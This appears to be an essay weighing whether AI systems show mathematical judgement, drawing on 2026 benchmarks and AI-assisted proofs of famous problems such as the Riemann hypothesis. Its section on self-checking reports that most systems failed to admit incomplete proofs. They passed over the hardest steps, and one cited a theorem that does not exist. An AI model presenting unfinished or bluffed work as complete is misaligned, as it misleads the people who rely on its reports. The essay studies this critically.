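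The benchmark may also understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model that finds a proof still has to formalize it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) compares two versions of the proof that settled the unit distance problem. The ordinary version is 18 pages, while the Lean version is 1.2 million lines, mainly because it builds up from scratch a deep result that the ordinary version cites.

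Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. These results show a lot about what machines can do with a large company's resources, but they show little about judgement unless we also know how many attempts failed.

### Can computing power replace judgement?

A system with weak priors can compensate by making more attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 have a 99% chance. This works only if a person or program can identify the successful attempt with little effort, as Lean can for formal proofs, and if the chance of success per attempt isn't tiny.

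First Proof's second round allows a rough comparison of systems, because three of the four relied mainly on the same model, GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI's entry asked the model each question once. The UCLA system built an elaborate procedure around it, spent 41 times as much, and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil spent less than UCLA and passed two problems that the single query failed. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports that, on the nine problems for which the system returned an answer, it solved six at about $350 per problem, while the single query solved four at about $12 per problem. The two extra solutions therefore cost about $1,500 each. Ten problems are too few to rank the systems, but in this round spending more did not always solve more problems.

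On the Erdős problems, the official run with Astra cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions. All the attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five, so the other three cost around $67,000 each. An earlier project on an easier list shows a similar pattern. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search program over 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, or 2.5%. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of the underlying problems unambiguously resolved.

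These sums are large for a mathematician but small for a leading AI company, which can pay for a great many bad ideas for each good one. Someone who only wants to know whether machines will settle a given open problem can therefore mostly ignore the question of judgement. Step 5 of the original argument, that a system without good priors will fail on any problem too large to search, doesn't specify how large is too large. Judgement matters more for predicting the method's limits. As proofs need more new ideas, costs should rise very steeply if success depends on broad search, but slowly if it depends on improving priors.

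### Do models notice their own mistakes?

A Lean-based test can't show whether an AI system can judge a proof for itself, because Lean checks the proof. First Proof's second round is more useful, since its systems had to determine for themselves when a written proof was finished.

They mostly decided badly. The editors' summaries mention an open admission of incompleteness in only five of the 22 failed submissions, and one of those five went on to argue as if the proof were complete. ProofCouncil clearly stated that its work on Guth's problem was partial. ChatGPT, given the same problem, quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth, which contains no such theorem. A mathematician who is good at spotting weak arguments would check the hardest step first, but the organisers noticed that the systems tended to pass over that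 step quickly, sometimes by calling it standard, while treating routine steps in great detail.

None of ChatGPT's five failures came with an admission, partly because OpenAI's prompt instructed the model to "not return until a complete proof is achieved". A student given that instruction before an exam might also bluff. Three of the five admissions came from Momus, but its developers said that a fault had caused the surrounding program to insert some disclaimers, so the underlying model may deserve less credit.

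The third round scored each problem from −1 to 1 and gave zero for declining, so a bad proof could score worse than no proof. Siege declined five of the ten problems, which is better than submitting bad proofs, but only three of the five proofs it did submit were good enough. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten, including at least four that Siege had declined. Deciding when to give up also takes judgement, and one round with one system that declines problems can't show how good machines are at it.

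### Who chooses the problems?

In almost all of this work, people supply the mathematical judgement. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* describes a project in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis, that began with an automated search of the literature for problems to attempt. When the researchers wanted harder problems, they chose them themselves, partly from conversations with other mathematicians. They also decided which of the machine's outputs were worth checking and which results were significant.

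Ravi Vakil's experience, recounted in Quanta Magazine, shows how hard it can be to separate the machine's contribution from the mathematicians'. He and his colleagues were studying how spheres fit inside certain geometric spaces, and they asked a system based on Gemini to prove a simple case. Its proof revealed a structure they hadn't noticed. From that they saw how a much more general argument should go, sketched it, and had the system fill in the details. Vakil asked, "Who is that idea due to?" One could say that the system supplied a clue that the mathematicians had the judgement to recognise.

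Adamczewski and Bloom say their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas" (intermediate results on the way to a theorem) is often much harder than proving them. Litt's remark counts slightly in the machines' favour, though, because Bloom provided the conjectures but no lemmas. When Astra proved a conjecture, it had to come up with any lemmas it needed.

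A study by Yang Ding of the University of Edinburgh looks at how people and machines present their work. Ding (2026), in *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving*, took 11 problems on which AI had reported a solution or major progress, and compared the AI accounts with 58 human papers about the same problems. Software trained on other papers scored each text for six qualities, such as how much it explains its method. Ding then matched texts of similar length and measured the differences in standard deviations, a unit for the usual spread among the human papers on a problem:

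| Quality | Which texts score higher | Difference | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims to resolve the problem | AI | 1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connections between fields | AI | 0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Explanation of methods | human | 1.18 | 0.53 to 1.85 |
| Questions for later research | human | 1.09 | 0.39 to 1.90 |
| Assumptions and limits | human | 0.72 | 0.19 to 1.27 |
| Generality | no clear difference | 0.12 | includes zero |

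This fits the picture of a widely read problem-solver with little interest in what comes next, but the comparison is biased. Most of the problems were still open when people wrote their papers, so those papers must largely contain partial results, which give an author more reason to say what remains to be done than a full solution does. Ding also notes that the study measures public texts and doesn't reveal how people or AI systems think. Comparing AI solutions with human solutions of similar problems would be more informative.

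### What is left of the argument from experience

The results most weaken the version of the argument based on missing data. A system can generate its own failed attempts, and by October 2026 the best one was answering nine out of ten unpublished research questions, whose solutions it could not have read. The weaker claim that machines do better when the literature contains something similar still stands. First Proof's organisers saw this repeatedly in June. Human mathematicians also do better in such cases, and nobody has measured whether machines depend on similar results more than people do.

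The evidence for the version about missing feedback is mixed. Where Lean can check the work, machines get better feedback than any student, and AlphaProof shows that they can learn priors from it. In ordinary written mathematics, the systems of June 2026 were poor at recognising their own bad proofs. Tao's complaint that models couldn't work out what a failed strategy meant for the next attempt is still largely untested, because scores record whether an attempt succeeded, not what the system learned from it. First Proof publishes its systems' logs, so researchers could study this now.

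The studies here provide almost no evidence against Klainerman's version, which is about body and imagination. He claims that machines can't invent new concepts and theories, but every study gave the machine a question in existing terms, so the results don't support his claim either.

### A test that would help

The most useful experiment would limit the number of attempts and include areas with little literature. Organisers might collect forty unpublished problems, twenty from crowded fields and twenty from areas with about a dozen papers each, and make the two halves about equally hard by asking contributors how long each problem took them. Each system would get three attempts per problem, with a tight limit on computation to prevent a huge search within one attempt. It would also assign a probability that each proof is correct before any referee reads it. The organisers would then repeat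 the experiment with three hundred attempts per problem.

They should also give the problems to people, such as doctoral students from a neighbouring field with a few weeks to work on them. First Proof has no such comparison, so we can't tell from its scores how a human newcomer would do. One contributor estimated that his problem, which no system passed in June, would take a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student in the area two or three weeks.

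The views predict different results. If Gowers is right about wasteful search, systems should do badly with three attempts and much better with three hundred. If they lack data, they should do well in crowded fields and badly in sparse ones, with a wider gap between the two than the students show. Solving 12 of 20 problems in crowded fields and 4 of 20 in sparse ones would be fairly convincing evidence of this, but 12 and 9 could easily be chance. If systems lack a mathematician's sense of what is likely to work, their stated probabilities will have poor Brier scores, however many problems they solve.

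The choice of problems also has to be fair. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on randomly sampled conjectures, which prevents anyone from building a test around a machine's known successes. Random sampling works less well in sparse areas, where there may be only a handful of conjectures and nobody has checked whether they are any good.

A machine that solved most of the sparse problems in three attempts, and identified which of its proofs were wrong, would have the judgement that machines lack according to the first two versions of the argument. Klainerman could still accept the result without changing his mind, because people would have supplied all forty questions and the definitions in them.

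## What the open problems solved in 2026 show

First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős used problems that people had chosen for testing machines. In 2026, AI systems also settled several far more famous problems outside any test, and mathematicians disagree about what that means. Some see the results as evidence of research ability, while others think the machines searched very quickly through methods that people had already developed.

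The distinction isn't sharp, because human mathematicians also prove most of their theorems by combining known methods. But one can still ask which parts of a proof nobody had written down before, and how much of that came from the machine.

### The unit distance problem

Erdős's 1946 problem is to place *n* points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, a typical point has four neighbours at distance one, which gives about 2*n* pairs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 gives more. Since 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4², a typical point in the original grid has 16 others at distance √65, counting swaps and changes of sign. After shrinking, those 16 points are one unit away, so there are about 8*n* pairs. Shrinking the original grid by √1,105 instead, where 1,105 = 65 × 17, gives 32 neighbours and about 16*n* pairs.

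A bigger grid has room for bigger numbers of this kind, so the number of pairs grows slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.01 or 1.0001, he expected the number of pairs to stay below *n* raised to that exponent once *n* is large enough.

OpenAI announced on 20 May that one of its models had refuted Erdős's unit distance conjecture. So for some exponent *c* above 1, there are arbitrarily large *n* for which *n* points in the plane can have more than *n*^*c* pairs at distance 1. The model's proof uses algebraic number theory, which was already connected to the problem because the older square grid construction depends on sums of two squares, the norms of the numbers *a* + *bi* with *a* and *b* integers. This fits the opinion that a suitable expert who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one.

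The ordinary proof is short enough for specialists to read. Noga Alon and other mathematicians published remarks on it the same month, and Will Sawin has since found a better proof. The machine mostly combined known mathematics in a new way, but people could learn from the combination, as they did for the sum-product problem.

Yang-Hui He reports that serious mathematicians prompted nearly all of the summer's results, and that they knew what to ask and could recognise an answer. For a precisely stated, eighty-year-old question, knowing what to ask contributes little to the proof.

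### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, the map (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*) has an inverse of the same kind, (*u*, *v*) → (*u* − *v*², *v*). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point, and for this map it equals 1 everywhere. If the determinant is a non-zero constant, the map has an inverse near each point. The Jacobian conjecture is that a single polynomial formula then undoes the map everywhere.

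In July Claude Fable found a counterexample in three dimensions. This also settles every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates and leave them unchanged. The two-dimensional case is still open. He has spent a month discussing it with chatbots, and reports that no human or machine has found a proof or a counterexample.

Checking a counterexample of this kind takes a few minutes with a computer algebra program. The program expands the determinant to confirm that it is constant, then checks that the map sends two different points to the same point.

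Blind search for this result would have been hopeless. Three polynomials of degree at most 7 in three variables have 360 coefficients between them, so even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ maps to try. The result is so easy to check that it still looks like a product of search, but something must have narrowed the choice to maps of a promising form. We can't tell from the finished formula how the model did this, or how many forms it tried first, so the case is weak evidence about judgement in either direction.

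### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*Δ*u* + *f*, with ∇·*u* = 0

Here *u* is the velocity at each point, *p* the pressure, *ν* the viscosity (how strongly the fluid resists flowing) and *f* any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up what pushes on it. The second equation means that the fluid doesn't compress. The prize problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down after a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. A proof of breakdown may use a smooth force *f* chosen to cause it, as OpenAI's proof of 8 September did.

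If all ten thousand agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked for 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of nonstop work by one agent. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives a reported cost of $15 million, which would be about $17 per agent-hour. A method that needs this much work could involve many failed attempts.

The system started from work that mathematicians had already done. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, released their own papers on 8 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. They proved that a smooth outside force can make solutions of some fluid equations break down. Because two groups got such similar results on the same day, the necessary ideas were probably already available. But the groups were not independent.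 Alpöge later wrote that OpenAI's earlier work had shown him the problem "was going to fall". Buckmaster said that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had urged him to remove Alpöge's name from their work because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called this claim "false and inflammatory".

The proof came with Lean code, but people found it hard to learn from. Almost a month after the proof's release, Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* reported that mathematicians were still trying to work out whether it was correct and whether it added anything to human understanding.

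On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which a singularity forms without any outside force. If it holds up, it resolves part of Klainerman's complaint, since nobody has to design an artificial force. It would still leave open his main question of whether breakdown happens only for exceptional starting conditions.

He sees no pattern in which subjects the machines' successes come from, but the summer results on his list all show that something exists. The list contains the solutions to the three problems above, a group that finite permutations can't approximate, and a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere. The autumn results took a different form.

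### The 722 papers of 6 October

Accounts of OpenAI's October release give different totals, mostly because they count different things. One account lists 722 papers on 372 open problems. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) gives 377 results, which is close to that number of problems, and Understanding AI gives 706 "significant results", which is probably closer to a count of papers.

Quanta Magazine reports that almost all of the proofs in OpenAI's release came from a simple prompt to a model. Of the five cases, this release is therefore the best evidence that a machine can produce proofs without a mathematician guiding it. The evidence would be stronger if we knew how many other problems OpenAI tried and how many attempts each success took.

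According to He, mathematicians generally agree that the results range from work at the level of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong. OpenAI did not formalize everything or check all the papers. By early December it had made three retractions, or 0.4% of the release, but that is a minimum because outsiders were still checking the rest. Most of the papers have no Lean code matching their main theorem, so anyone who wants to cite one should check for it first.

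Even so, the release changed some minds. Over lunch soon afterwards, Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, told He, "I think I have chosen a good time to retire." For years, Wiles had calmly answered He's enthusiasm for AI with counterexamples.

The most important result was probably the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, for which the release included two different proofs. The interesting zeros of the zeta function lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, at horizontal positions between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that they are all at exactly 1/2, and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that they all lie to the left of some fixed position short of 1. Before October, nobody had ruled out zeros arbitrarily close to 1.

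The positions of the zeros limit how far the number of primes can differ from its predicted value. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰. If all the zeros are at 1/2, the prediction is off by roughly 10⁵⁰ at most, ignoring smaller factors. If we only know that they are to the left of 0.9, the prediction could be off by roughly 10⁹⁰.

This is a claim about infinitely many zeros, so no single example could establish it. Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that he had never expected to see it proved in his lifetime. He also said the proof uses many things that people had toyed with but had perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to put together. He is describing recombination, but foresight about which ideas belong together is a large part of what mathematicians mean by judgement. A sceptic who dismisses the proof as mere recombination would have to explain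 why no person had managed it.

### How Alpöge and Claude reached the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic's first known attempt on the Riemann hypothesis failed. Live Science reports that in late July Jarred Sumner, working for the company, asked an unreleased version of Claude to solve the problem, and that it tried more than 600 approaches. They then turned to a more realistic, related problem and made progress, which Anthropic published on 10 August. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine confirmed this progress with a different, more intuitive argument, then used it to learn more about the distribution of primes.

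Alpöge began working on the hypothesis in earnest on 6 October. His timeline, in the note he published with the proof and quoted by thezvi, starts with a "Stepanov determinant" that OpenAI had announced that day. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) lists the later steps. Alpöge tried to adapt existing methods, and by 20 October he was exploring several approaches, including the distribution of primes. On 15 November he and Claude made their breakthrough by combining several methods, and the next day they reached the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions.

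The central idea goes back to Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new way to count the solutions of equations in finite number systems. He constructed a polynomial that vanishes many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 can vanish at most 1,000 times in total, so if it vanishes 10 times at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians use derivatives to show that a polynomial vanishes repeatedly at a point. But doing the same with the integers would be something like "differentiating whole numbers", according to Alpöge's note.

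Alpöge's simplified setting combined two different ideas, one of which he describes as already new and shocking. It led to a chain of theta lifts, which are known constructions that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link in the chain imitates one repeated zero. Claude proposed using √*X* links to count the primes up to *X*, so counting the primes up to a million takes a thousand links. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end.

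Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reports that Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. The failure in July supports him, because hundreds of attempts without a number theorist in charge led nowhere, while six weeks with one led to a proof. But OpenAI published its determinant between the two attempts, and Anthropic may have used a stronger model in the autumn, so the attempts don't show what the same model would have done in October with the determinant but without Alpöge.

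### Who checked the Riemann proof, and when

Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code, but no ordinary paper. The note said that Claude's written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he said on 23 November that this claim had been a joke and apologised for the reactions. The joke was about the written version and didn't affect the code.

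The Lean and Mathlib communities used several independent checkers for their certification of 21 November (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The communities ran the checkers on an inert copy so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

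Most of the apparent conflicts between reports from those days about how much was finished disappear when the reports are read in chronological order. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* describes how things stood on the morning of the announcement.

| Date in November | State of the checks | Account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | An independent project had confirmed that its copy matched Alpöge's files, but its full check was still running | International Business Times |
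| 21 | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof | Mint |
| 22 | Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all 175,187 files without errors; two further runs with Lean's official kernel, which had already accepted each file separately, were unfinished | ENTER.CO |
| 26 | Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking a much shorter version | Techno-Science |

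Sutherland also checked whether the proof, even if valid, might prove the wrong statement. According to HeadTopics, he confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also tested whether he could use that statement to derive others known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Given all these checks, an error in the formal proof is very unlikely.

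The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize. On 20 November it still listed the problem as unsolved, and it requires a solution to be published in a qualifying outlet, which a personal website with code on it is not. In December The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quoted the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that discussions were continuing.

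### From 17 million lines to fifteen steps

The day after the announcement, mathematicians could be confident that the theorem was true without knowing how the proof worked. This angered some of them. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have prepared a readable account first, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Brian Conrad of Stanford found it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof one doesn't fully understand.

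Much of the code's length turned out to be unnecessary. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes how volunteers tried to delete everything the final theorem didn't use, but could remove only about 8%, and what remained wouldn't compile. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two complete rewrites, a readable one of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented computer, whereas the new version takes one or two hours on an ordinary machine.

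Sernau said that he had expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, simplified it across the old file boundaries, and packed it up again. Some parts needed entirely different arguments. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and people mainly gave direction.

The seventeen million lines of code don't measure how deep or new the argument is. The volunteers estimated that the final argument needs only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds tools, many of them established theories that were not yet in Mathlib. Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem took about fourteen million lines, according to He, although mathematicians have understood a proof since the 1990s.

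Readable accounts also appeared quickly. WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expected mathematicians to shorten the argument to under 10,000 pages and perhaps under 1,000. By the end of November there were versions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, the second by Bartosz Naskręcki. Rubinstein had explained the basic argument in 15 steps and written a 265-page draft, which still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results.

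Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* cautions that AI did much of the work on the two longest versions, and that no independent person had reviewed either in full. A reader who relies on them is partly trusting a machine to explain a proof that a machine produced. Lean can confirm each formal step, but not that the accompanying English describes it correctly.

### New mathematics or a new connection?

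In March 2026 Tao said that mathematicians expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Mathematicians can use the proof to test that expectation.

Keating's first impression was that the ingredients were completely different from those in OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof. That is some evidence of new ideas, but ingredients that differ from OpenAI's could still be old. James Maynard, also of Oxford, thought it was too early to say how much of the argument was deep theory-building and how much used existing techniques.

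Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist at Jean Monnet University in France, was delighted to find that it "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". The volunteers found that most of the code builds tools from established theories. Both findings sound like recombination on a scale no person could manage.

According to Root.cz, Rubinstein's more specific account describes a surprising link from the distribution of primes to elliptic curves, complex multiplication (an extra symmetry of some of these curves) and theta functions. A central idea is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In the simplest form of this argument, a whole number that is divisible by 1,024 but smaller than 1,024 in size must be zero.

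The general shape of the argument is old. David Hilbert similarly compared a whole number's divisibility with its size in his 1893 proof that *e* is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Theta functions aren't new to the subject either, since Riemann used one in his 1859 paper to prove a basic symmetry of the zeta function. Using a chain of theta lifts in place of repeated zeros seems to be new.

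The second half of Tao's expectation therefore seems to have been at least loosely right. The proof uses a connection that nobody had used in this way, although parts of it link areas that had already been linked for more than a century. Nobody has yet identified a new type of mathematics in the proof. But Tao's remark is hard to prove wrong, because he allowed for either outcome and people can always dispute whether two areas were already connected.

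The proof may still contain a new theory. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of certain larger number systems. A check the next day showed that the code compiles but assumes three outside theorems, and somebody still has to confirm that the code states them correctly. If the method keeps working in new settings, mathematicians will have more reason to regard it as a theory rather than a trick for one problem.

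### Masullo's human proof

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil drew attention to another proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician living in Rome, had worked on it for almost twelve years and had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. His 940-page draft takes a completely different approach. He didn't use AI, partly because he feared that a model might later reproduce his ideas without crediting him.

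Masullo says the draft is "in no way in a state that is fit for submission" and has many imperfections that need fixing. Conrad considers it credible and sees no major gaps, but he supervised Masullo's doctorate, so his opinion is informed but not independent. Mathematicians were still working through the draft in late November.

If Masullo's proof is correct, one person was able to prove the Riemann hypothesis without a machine. That would weaken the suggestion that only a system that had learned all of number theory could solve the problem. It would also allow an unusually good comparison between a human proof and a machine-assisted proof of the same result, written independently. Specialists could list the new definitions in each and see which ones other people adopt. If the draft has a fatal gap, it will show little about machines, since people have been producing flawed proofs of the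 hypothesis for generations.

### What each side can claim

Mathematicians who think that machines lack judgement can point out that the hardest of these results had the most human guidance. They can also cite the 600 failed approaches in July and the hundred years of agent time spent on Navier–Stokes, both of which fit Gowers's suspicion that the models try many ideas until one works. The bloated Lean code is weaker evidence for them, because a model can write up a proof wastefully without having found it that way. They have the most trouble explaining the October release. If the model produced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis from a simple prompt, either it had good judgement about which ideas to combine, or search can replace judgement on much harder problems than they expected.

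Experts who see no barrier to human-level reasoning can cite the trend as evidence. In May a model used a technique from a neighbouring field to build a counterexample, and by October one had proved a statement about all the zeros of the zeta function. But these experts can't yet claim that machines create new theories. People had posed all the famous questions here long before, so even if machines answered every one, we still wouldn't know whether a machine can decide what to study.

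The Riemann proof as it stood on 21 November is the clearest example yet for people who think theorems are the wrong measure. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the object of mathematics is the question "why?", which the release didn't answer at all. But explanations followed within weeks. Sawin and Lamzouri both improved on machine results and helped people understand them better, and Rubinstein produced his outline of the Riemann proof with help from three AI systems. If readable explanations keep arriving this quickly, understanding will often be only delayed. People did part of the explaining, though, which matters to those who think theorems are the wrong measure.

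### What would decide between new ideas and recombination

The most useful thing to find out is where the chain of theta lifts came from. Specialists could search for an earlier source for each of Rubinstein's 15 steps, including sources in other branches of mathematics that express the same idea in different words. If they find sources for every step and for the plan that joins them, the proof is recombination, however impressive. If the chain or another central definition has no earlier equivalent, and number theorists start to use it on other problems, the proof contains a new idea.

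That would still leave open whose idea it was. Alpöge writes in his note that the simplified setting "led us" to examine chains of theta lifts, which doesn't make clear whether he or Claude thought of it. The transcripts from 20 October to 15 November would show who first proposed the chain and how many alternatives Claude had suggested. If Claude proposed it after a few attempts, Klainerman would have a serious counterexample to explain. If Alpöge proposed it, or picked it out of thousands of Claude's suggestions, the sceptics' account of the division of labour would be about right.

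Anthropic could also run an experiment that will be difficult for anyone else, because newer models have probably been trained on the proof. It could take a saved copy of the model from October, give it OpenAI's determinant and nothing from Alpöge, and ask it twenty times to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It could then repeat this with Alpöge's simplified setting included. Several successes without the setting would suggest that the model had needed little guidance from him. If the model succeeded only with the setting, Alpöge's choice of that setting was probably the decisive judgement.

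## How mathematicians' predictions about open problems have turned out

Experts who predict what machines will prove rely partly on their sense of how hard the problems are. Mathematicians have made such judgements about each other's prospects for more than a century, so we can check how accurate those judgements have been. The Riemann proof settled the last part of a prediction by David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of the early twentieth century.

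### Hilbert's three problems

Carl Ludwig Siegel arrived in Göttingen as a student in 1919 and heard Hilbert lecture on questions about numbers that look simple but are extremely hard. Constance Reid tells the story in her biography of Hilbert, in a passage quoted by Cosgrave, in *Hilbert's seventh problem. Gelfond, Schneider*. Hilbert gave three examples:

- The Riemann hypothesis. There had been a lot of recent progress, and he was very hopeful that he would live to see a proof.
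- Fermat's Last Theorem. This seemed to need entirely new methods, but perhaps the youngest people in the room would live to see it solved.
- The transcendence of 2^√2, the property that Hilbert himself had proved for *e* as a young man. Nobody in the room would live to see that.

Mathematicians solved the three problems in the opposite order to the one Hilbert had predicted. In 1929 Aleksandr Gelfond proved that 2^√−2 is transcendental, and Siegel soon adapted the argument to 2^√2. Hilbert wanted to publish Siegel's solution, but Siegel refused because he expected Gelfond to find it himself. Another Russian, Rodion Kuzmin, published a proof in 1930. Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994. The Riemann hypothesis was not solved until 2026, 83 years after Hilbert died.

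The prediction about Fermat was nearly right, since an eighteen-year-old in the audience in 1920 would have been 92 in 1994, and Hilbert did say "perhaps". The other two were badly wrong, in opposite directions. But a random ordering of three problems would exactly reverse the true order one time in six, so the ranking alone doesn't show that Hilbert was a poor judge.

His reasons are more informative. He had included the third problem, in a more general form, in his famous list of 23 problems in 1900, and was certain that solving it would require "entirely new methods". Gelfond's method was new, but it was close to something already in print. In 1916 George Pólya had considered functions that are smooth everywhere in the complex plane and take whole-number values at 0, 1, 2 and so on. He proved that any such function that grows more slowly than 2^*z* must be a polynomial. The argument goes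 like this:

1. Write the function as a sum of simple polynomials, with coefficients *A*₀, *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on.
2. Because the function's values are whole numbers, *n*! × *A*ₙ is a whole number for every *n*.
3. Because the function grows slowly, *n*! × *A*ₙ is smaller than 1 in size once *n* is large enough.
4. The only such whole number is zero, so the sum stops and the function is a polynomial.

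Gelfond's proof that *e*^π is transcendental works the same way. If *e*^π solved a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, then so would the value of *e*^(π*z*) at every point *a* + *bi* with *a* and *b* whole. Gelfond used those points to write this function as a similar sum. The function's growth limits the *n*th coefficient to at most about *e*^(−*n* log *n*), while any nonzero coefficient would have to be at least about *e*^(−½*n* log *n*). These limits conflict for large *n*, so those coefficients must be zero and *e*^(π*z*) must be a polynomial, which it isn't.

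Hilbert knew that nobody had a method for the problem, but he apparently didn't realize that a four-year-old theorem about a different question contained much of the missing idea.

Hilbert made the opposite mistake with the Riemann hypothesis. He seems to have taken recent progress on the problem as a sign that a solution was near. In 1914 G. H. Hardy proved that infinitely many of the zeros lie on the line where Riemann expected all of them, and Derbyshire (2003), in *Prime Obsession*, counts a result of J. E. Littlewood from the same year among the earliest major advances. But Hardy's result still allows infinitely many zeros to lie elsewhere.

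### Other ways to be wrong, and one way to be right

Fermat's Last Theorem seemed out of reach even to mathematicians whose work contributed to its proof. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that it would follow from a conjecture connecting elliptic curves with modular forms, a family of highly symmetric functions. Numberphile's *Fermats Last Theorem with Ken Ribet* compares the whole proof to a huge jigsaw puzzle, with Ribet supplying one of the last pieces. Ribet has said that he and most of his colleagues thought the conjecture was inaccessible, and that he didn't try to prove it. Andrew Wiles started work on the conjecture that year, and eight years later he had proved enough of it to establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

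Gaps between primes are a similar case. In 2005 Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım showed that, if a certain unproved assumption holds, infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other. Specialists couldn't remove the assumption until 2013, when Yitang Zhang, a little-known lecturer at the University of New Hampshire, proved the result without it for a distance of 70 million. Within about a year others had reduced this to 246. The proof surprised the field, but surprise is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than a dated prediction that failed.

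Mathematicians can also be wrong about whether a statement is true. Gauss's logarithmic integral estimates the number of primes up to *x* more accurately than *x*/log *x* does. Up to a million, it gives about 78,628 primes, while the actual number is 78,498. Littlewood proved in 1914 that this estimate is too low infinitely often. It had been natural to believe that it was always too high, because it is in every case anyone has checked. The first exception is probably somewhere near 10³¹⁶. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* lists announcements from July 2026 that a 153-year-old conjecture of Maxwell's and a 30-year-old one by Dinitz, Garg and Goemans are false.

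Mathematicians probably guess right more often than wrong, although such reversals get a lot of attention. Lipton (2024), in *Guess Which Way?*, writes that many problems turn out as people had guessed, and gives the four-colour theorem as an example. But people can guess the answer correctly without knowing when it will be proved, as with Fermat's Last Theorem, which people believed for centuries before there was a proof.

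Hilbert's most ambitious prediction failed in yet another way. In a 1930 address in his home city of Königsberg, he insisted that every mathematical problem is solvable, and he read the ending on the radio, according to MAA's *David Hilbert's Radio Address*. He also had a programme to prove, by simple, finite reasoning, that the axioms of mathematics never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem in the same city the day before Hilbert's address. His second, published in 1931, says that consistent axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove their own consistency. The simpler reasoning Hilbert wanted to use can't prove it either, as long as the axioms include that reasoning. Any predicted date for completing the original programme would therefore have been wrong.

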